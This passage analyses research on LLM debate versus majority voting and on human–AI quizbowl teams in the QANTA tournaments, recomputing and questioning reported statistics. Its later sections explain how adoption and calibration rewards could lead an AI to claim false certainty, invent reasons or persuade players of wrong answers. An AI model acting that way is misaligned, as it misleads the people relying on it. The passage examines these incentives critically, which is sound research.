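A team can also vote without discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion and voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of the same model. It tested several forms of discussion, including one where every member saw every answer and one where each saw only some. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

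| Model | One copy alone | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Most of the gain over a single copy came from voting, and adding discussion lowered the average. For Qwen, that drop depends heavily on two sets of math problems. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen averaged 70.3% with two rounds of open discussion and 69.1% with voting. Llama still did better with voting on those five, averaging 66.1% against 64.7% with discussion.

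Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each member keeps a count for each possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the member adds one to the matching count for each answer it saw in that round, including its own.

Suppose five members each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right. Adding these gives six counts out of ten for the right answer, which is still 60%. In general, if a member has S counts, a share p of them for the right answer, and sees n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new share is

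(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p

In any one discussion, the team may move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

A vote does better because the members answer independently. On a yes-or-no question, the majority answer of these five members would be right 68% of the time. If they first discuss the question for one round under this model, this falls to about 67%. Each member is still right 60% of the time on average, but they have all shifted in the same direction, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

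The neutral result depends on several assumptions:

- The members start with the same beliefs. (More generally, each member's belief must match the average belief of those it hears from.)
- Everyone answers at the same time and sees everyone's answers.
- A member reacts only to how many people gave each answer, not to their reasons.
- Every answer counts equally, whether it is right or wrong.

Real discussions can turn out better or worse than the model predicts. A single copy of Qwen averaged 81% on arithmetic, but five copies averaged only 54% after what seems to be the first round of discussion. On StrategyQA, the Llama pairs' average accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points. In Pappu and colleagues' teams of different models, discussion beat voting on all five benchmarks. On HLE, voting scored 14% and discussion scored 28%. GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as its teammates there, so when every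 model had an equal vote, they outvoted many of its right answers.

### The assumption that selective acceptance breaks

When a model accepts good corrections and resists bad ones, the assumption that every answer counts equally no longer holds. The team then gains more right answers than it loses, so its average accuracy rises.

Choi and colleagues show how much this could help by having each copy keep any right answer it gives, whatever its teammates say, which is a resistance rate of 100%. With this rule, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds of open discussion was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. Nobody could use the method in practice because it needs the correct answers. Two realistic substitutes, which favor the previous round's majority answer, improved on ordinary discussion, but their average accuracy was slightly lower than voting's.

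Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a member's own judgment to the model. After reading the discussion, the member adds m further counts according to its assessment of the arguments. If a share c of these goes to the right answer, its expected belief becomes

p + m(c − p)/(S + n + m)

In the example with five starting counts and five answers, suppose the member's judgment of the arguments adds two counts, with 80% of them on the right answer. Its expected belief in that answer rises from 60% to about 63% (0.6 + 0.4/12). If only 40% of them were on the right answer, its expected belief would fall by the same amount. So discussion helps only if a member judges the arguments better than it first answered the question.

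The neutral result can be true alongside another finding that seems to conflict with it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that a team's next answers should be more accurate if someone has already given a right answer than if nobody has. That compares two different discussions, while neutrality compares the same discussion before and after a round.

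Confidence is another way to give right answers more weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence their teammates stated. They also started discussions from a more varied set of answers, so the right one was more likely to be among them. Their methods beat ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of questions. Using confidence this way depends on it being informative. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) finds that the raw confidence scores of two different models often failed to show which one was right. When GPT-4o-mini and a Phi model discussed MMLU questions, final accuracy was 80.1% with raw scores and 83.5% with calibrated ones.

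### The missing comparisons

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't compare their teams with a vote that uses the same amount of computing. When two models disagree, an equal vote is a tie, and a vote weighted by the log-odds of each model's average accuracy always goes to the larger model. The natural comparison is with the larger model answering several times and choosing its most common answer. A four-turn discussion includes two replies from each model, and the smaller model's replies take little computing, so the same amount would produce only two or three answers from the larger one. A vote among so few answers might not be hard to beat, but nobody has run this comparison.

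Liu, Chen and colleagues come closer to answering this question, using math problems. During training, they rewarded a model for correct answers both when it worked alone and after it had read two of its own solutions, which usually had conflicting answers. Five copies of their trained Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% by voting on their initial answers and 61.6% after one round of discussion. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores were 54.2% and 53.6%, so the extra training turned a slight loss from discussion into a gain of about five points.

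However, the discussion used ten replies per question and the vote used five. When the same trained model voted over 32 answers per question on three of the four test sets and 4 on the other, it averaged 65%. That beats the discussion, but the vote used more than three times as many replies on those three sets. A fair test would compare the discussion with a vote over ten answers.

Persuasion-Balanced Training also has not been tested in larger teams. Its training conversations always had two participants, so the model never had to decide how much weight to give two teammates who agree, or whether they might share a source. Pappu and colleagues found that teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw no such decline in teams made up of copies of a smaller trained model. Discussion beat a vote on the initial answers by 4.7 points with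 three copies, 3.5 with five and 6.1 with seven.

Every member of those math teams had the same training, but in the trivia experiment only the larger model was trained. Two balanced models might do better, because each could recognize a right answer that the other recalled. They might also keep disagreeing until the turns ran out, since the untrained partner probably helped the pair agree by giving way easily.

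## What happens when the teammates are human trivia players?

The teams in those experiments were all made up of language models. Gor and colleagues observed people and AI systems playing together in two quizbowl tournaments in June 2025, one in person and one online. The 23 human players averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience and formed nine teams. The 16 AI agents, each a program built around one or more language models, came from an open competition. Entrants used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

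Before each round, every team chose two agents, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp, so they had to judge each agent by how it played. Teams tended to choose the better agents first. The correlation between an agent's popularity and the points it earned was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, though the online figure could be due to chance because each tournament had only eight agents.

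Over 24 games, the teams had to decide whether to let one of their agents answer without first seeing its answer, and whether to adopt an agent's answer once they had seen it.

### Letting an AI answer unseen

Any player or agent can interrupt a "tossup" question by buzzing in. A right answer earns ten points, while a wrong one loses five and bars the whole team from trying again. The humans can't check an agent's answer before it counts, but they can mute the agent for the rest of the game. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, and an agent buzzed in with Willy Wonka at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

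If an agent's answer is right with probability p, buzzing in earns an average of

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

points, which is positive whenever p is above one third. But the buzz also uses up the team's only attempt. If the agent's teammates would otherwise have earned an average of six points, the agent should buzz only when p is above 11/15, or about 73%. Muting can therefore pay even when an agent is usually right. In the tournaments, 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong, compared with 20% of human ones.

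The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams and gained them 79% of the points that perfect muting would have. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. The estimate is uncertain because when an agent buzzed early and answered wrongly, nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly had the agent stayed silent.

Teams muted agents too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. Some lateness is hard to avoid, since a team usually has to see a few mistakes before it knows that an agent is unreliable. The paper also reports that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which can't be right. The early mutes were 9.8 questions early on average, so even if the late mutes counted as zero, the overall average would be only 0.18 × 9.8 = 1.8 questions early. The average was probably 3.4 questions too late.

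### Adopting an answer the team has seen

On the three-part bonus questions, as in the boron example, the humans record a guess before they see the agents' answers and explanations. QANTA, the competition series that includes these tournaments, asks for explanations of at most 30 words. A muted agent still makes suggestions on these questions, because the humans can judge them before giving a final answer. The table gives the percent accuracy on these questions.

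| Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans' guess before seeing the AI answers | 42.8 |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4 |
| The better AI answer on each question | 77.6 |
| At least one human or AI answer right | 81.2 |
| Team's final answer | 81.7 |

The teams did better than someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers, which would require already knowing the right one. They also scored slightly above 81.2%, the most they could have scored by choosing only among the answers already given. Gor and colleagues report that teams found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where nobody had started with it, which must mean 5.5% of all bonus parts to fit the other figures. Some teams may have found the answer in an AI's explanation, and others may have thought of it while discussing the suggestions.

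The rise from 42.8% to 81.7% probably overstates what the AI systems contributed. The humans' first guess earned no points, and they had more time to think before the final answer. No team made a second attempt without AI help, so the study can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the extra time.

Much of the gain also came without real disagreement. In about half of the cases, the humans had no answer or weren't confident in their answer. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases.

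### What the 3.9% and 1.7% count

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer and gave up a right answer 1.7% of the time. The appendix defines both rates precisely:

- **Missed corrections** are cases where the team kept its guess, as a share of those where the guess was wrong and the right answer appeared somewhere in an AI's output, including its explanation.
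- **Right answers given up** are cases where the team switched, as a share of those where its guess was right and at least one AI was wrong.

A team that switched from its own wrong answer to another wrong one therefore doesn't count as missing a correction. The table shows both rates, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes.

| Situation | Missed corrections | Right answers given up |
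|---|---|---|
| All cases | 39 of 998 (3.9%) | 11 of 666 (1.7%) |
| The two AIs agreed with each other | 3 of 417 (0.7%) | 0 of 421 (0%) |
| The two AIs disagreed | 36 of 581 (6.2%) | 11 of 245 (4.5%) |
| At least one AI agreed with the humans | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 3 of 604 (0.5%) |
| Neither AI agreed with the humans | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |
| Humans confident | 30 of 178 (16.9%) | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |
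| Humans unsure | 9 of 820 (1.1%) | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |

These group sizes don't match the definitions. The two groups shouldn't overlap, because a guess can't be both right and wrong, yet together they contain 1,664 cases, more than the 1,440 bonus responses the study reports. The 666 cases also include at least 359 in which both AIs gave the same right answer as the humans, so neither AI's suggestion could have misled them. Without those cases, teams gave up a right answer about 4% of the time.

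The 3.9% is also low partly because the humans were unsure in most of the cases it covers. When they were confident and wrong, they missed 17% of corrections, which is an acceptance rate of 83%. Those cases are more comparable to a language model that has committed to an answer. The players' resistance rate was 87% when neither AI supported their right answer. Few of the untrained models in earlier experiments did as well on both measures, though their tests were very different.

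Some losses don't appear in these rates. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question about capital cities whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams had discussed the right answer but moved towards the AI suggestions, Bonn and Brussels. The study counts only the guesses that teams record, so if a team drops a player's right answer without ever recording it, that doesn't count as an error.

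### When one AI supports a wrong answer

Teams missed 64.5% of corrections when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the humans and the other AI was right, but only 2% when neither AI agreed with the humans' wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

Judging by the same data, the players were mostly being sensible. In 245 cases, the humans were right and the AIs disagreed with each other. Neither AI agreed with the humans in at most 62 of these, so one AI shared their right answer in at least 183. The humans and one AI shared a wrong answer while the other AI was right in only 31 cases. So when the humans and one AI agreed against the other AI, and one side was right, the shared answer was right at least about 86% of the time (183 of 214 cases).

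Under the switching rule, keeping the shared answer is a good default, but the players did better than that. They abandoned the shared answer in 11 of the 31 cases where it was wrong, and in only 3 cases where it was right. A team that generally trusted such agreement less would probably lose more right answers than it gained.

In one of the successful corrections, Magicarp agreed with the humans at 95% confidence and another agent disagreed at 80%. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the question's text, and switched to the right answer.

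The 64.5% is also imprecise because it comes from only 31 cases. In the conference proceedings version, Gor and colleagues give 60.7% in the abstract and 57.6% in the introduction.

### Is it always safe to follow two AIs that agree?

One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. The table shows how many decisions teams made for each reason, again calculated from percentages, and how often the final answer was right.

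| Basis for the decision | Decisions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs agreed | 375 | 100.0% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The 100% in the first row means that no team gave up its own right answer for a wrong one that both AIs shared. It doesn't mean that two agreeing AIs were always right, because the researchers left out every case in which neither the humans nor either AI had the right answer. If the humans were wrong and followed two AIs that gave the same wrong answer, the table omits that mistake.

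On about 19% of bonus parts, or roughly 270, nobody started with the right answer. The paper doesn't report how often the AIs agreed on a wrong answer in these cases and the team followed them, but if it happened 60 times, the true success rate for following agreement would be 375 out of 435, or 86%. The paper states that teams gave up more than 10% of their right answers when the AIs agreed on a wrong one, but its breakdown shows no such losses. All 11 losses happened when the AIs disagreed with each other, and in 8 of them neither AI supported the humans' answer.

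The evidence on confidence is much thinner. Gor and colleagues conclude that an AI's stated confidence is barely better than chance at settling disagreements, but only 11 decisions in the table relied on it. Six of those were right, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 80%. Different people built the agents and used different methods to produce the confidence scores, so there is still good reason to doubt that one agent's 93% was comparable to another's 87%.

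### Which explanations do players trust?

The researchers measured 57 features of the AI explanations, including length, quotation marks and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the players chose.

GPT-4o's rating of whether an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and its rating of coherence predicted correctness 72% of the time. The players' choices depended more on surface features. Quotation marks predicted their choices 70% of the time, similarity in meaning to the question 66%, and words shared with the question 63%, but none of these predicted correctness well. Only GPT-4o's rating of whether an explanation cited specific clues was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

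AI answers were right about 59% of the time, so always predicting "right" would score about 59%, and the best feature improved on that by about 17 points. GPT-4o may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself. If it rated explanations of correct answers higher for that reason, its ratings would predict correctness without identifying anything the players could have seen in the explanations.

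Poor explanations can also make people reject a right answer. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a University of Maryland magazine article about the research, reports that players sometimes kept a wrong answer because the AI gave no logical case for the right one. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. But an agent could also learn to quote the question in support of a wrong answer, so any reward for being convincing has to depend on whether the answer is right, as it does in LACIE.

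### Scoring an AI by its effect on a simulated player

Testing every agent with human players would be slow, so QANTA also runs an automatic leaderboard, the *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* (2026), with GPT-4o-mini as a simulated player. The main score on bonus questions, Effect, is the player's accuracy with the AI's answer, confidence and explanation minus its accuracy without them. Adoption is how often the player uses the AI's answer instead of its own. The table gives some of the 2026 results in percent, with Effect in percentage points.

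| System | Accuracy | Adoption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-bonus2 | 88.7 | 32.7 | +17.1 |
| QANTA41_Bonus_V1 | 89.1 | 33.8 | +16.4 |
| qb-phi35-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| qb-hermes3-llama8b | 53.6 | 47.8 | −14.0 |
| qb-qwen25-1p5b | 16.7 | 50.4 | −27.3 |

The simulated player adopted about half of the answers from a system that was right only a sixth of the time. The player adopted fewer answers from the best systems, perhaps because those systems more often gave the answer it already had. A high adoption rate therefore doesn't show that a system is a good teammate, and a system trained to maximize adoption would learn to persuade players to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

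Effect is a much better training reward. Like any reward for a teammate's correct final answer, it favors persuading the player only when the AI's answer is more likely to be right than the player's, and it gives a score of zero to a system that never persuades anyone.

But Effect doesn't reward the AI for stating its confidence honestly. Suppose the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right and the player's has a 40% chance. The AI then scores highest by using whatever wording gets its answer adopted, even if that means claiming to be 99% sure or inventing a reason. It would also learn what persuades GPT-4o-mini, which seems much more gullible than the players in the tournaments.

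The leaderboard's separate calibration score wouldn't fix this. It depends on the average absolute gap between stated confidence and the result, not on the squared gap, which encourages honest reporting. An AI that is right 70% of the time has an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it says 70%, but only 0.30 if it says 100%. The score therefore rewards an AI for claiming certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

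*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes QANTA41_Bonus_V1, part of the entry that led the overall leaderboard. Das and Provath "explicitly optimized for adoption" by shortening explanations and cutting hedged language, because they had found that hedging made people less willing to use the answers. They attribute the 33.8% adoption rate to human participants, but by QANTA's definition it measures GPT-4o-mini's behavior. Cutting hedges can also remove a useful warning. The system still gives a confidence score, but they didn't test whether players use it to reject the system's mistakes.

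The competition's incentives have changed too. Boyd-Graber Ying (2025) told prospective players in *June 14 Human-AI Trivia Competition at the University of Maryland* that the computer that best helped its human team would win. For 2026, QANTA's *Computer Rules* instead base prizes on a system's own answers, timing and size, and offer only unofficial recognition for improving human accuracy.

### Paying for advice

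Under the 2026 rules, teams also decide whether to look at the AI suggestions at all, a decision the 2025 games didn't measure. QANTA's *Human Rules* award ten points for a right answer on a bonus part if the humans don't look, but only five if they do, so looking is worthwhile only if it would at least double the team's chance of being right.

At the 2025 accuracies, a team that never looked would average 0.428 × 10 = 4.3 points per part, and one that always looked would average 0.817 × 5 = 4.1. The best policy is to look only when unsure, so players have to judge their own knowledge before they see anyone else's answer. After looking, a team can also earn one point by declining to answer, if nobody had the right answer. This rule gives the team a reason to notice when everyone is probably wrong, which the 2025 scoring didn't.

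### What an AI teammate could learn from these games

The teams' final answers were still wrong on 18.3% of bonus parts. On 13.3% of parts, nobody had started with the right answer and the team failed to find it. On the other 5%, someone had the right answer but the team didn't choose it. Teams did find the right answer on a further 5.5% of parts where nobody had started with it. Knowing more answers would therefore help these teams more than arguing better for the ones they had.

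Better arguments from an AI would matter most when the humans are confident in a wrong answer and another AI supports it. The dissenting AI can't persuade the players by sounding surer, and usually it shouldn't persuade them, because an answer with that much support is right most of the time. It can help by pointing to a clue that doesn't fit the answer, which the players can check themselves. On tossups, an agent should also consider how good its teammates are, because the confidence it needs before buzzing in depends on what they would have scored without it.

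It's unclear whether such training would work, because Gor and colleagues only observed the games. They didn't assign explanations or confidence scores at random, so the agents may have written clearer explanations for easier questions. Teams got better at choosing between disagreeing AIs on the hardest questions, from 27% right in the first round to 75% later. But each round had its own theme, and weaker teams dropped out before the playoffs, so learning may not explain all of the improvement.

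The players were also experienced competitors, and QANTA's results list one of the study's authors on the team that came second in person. People who know less would have fewer ways to check a suggestion, and the players relied on their own knowledge in 231 of the 307 decisions that didn't rely on AI agreement.

The agents' models are now well behind the best available, and the question writers targeted the weaknesses of AI systems. If an AI were right on 95% of questions, the humans could improve on its answers at most 5% of the time, and a team that often overruled it would almost certainly lose points. Such a team may not see the same benefit from teamwork as the 2025 teams did, or the same balance between the two kinds of error.

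The agents also never saw the humans' guesses or revised their own answers, so the games show how people respond to an AI's suggestion, but not whether a model trained to accept good corrections would accept one from a person.
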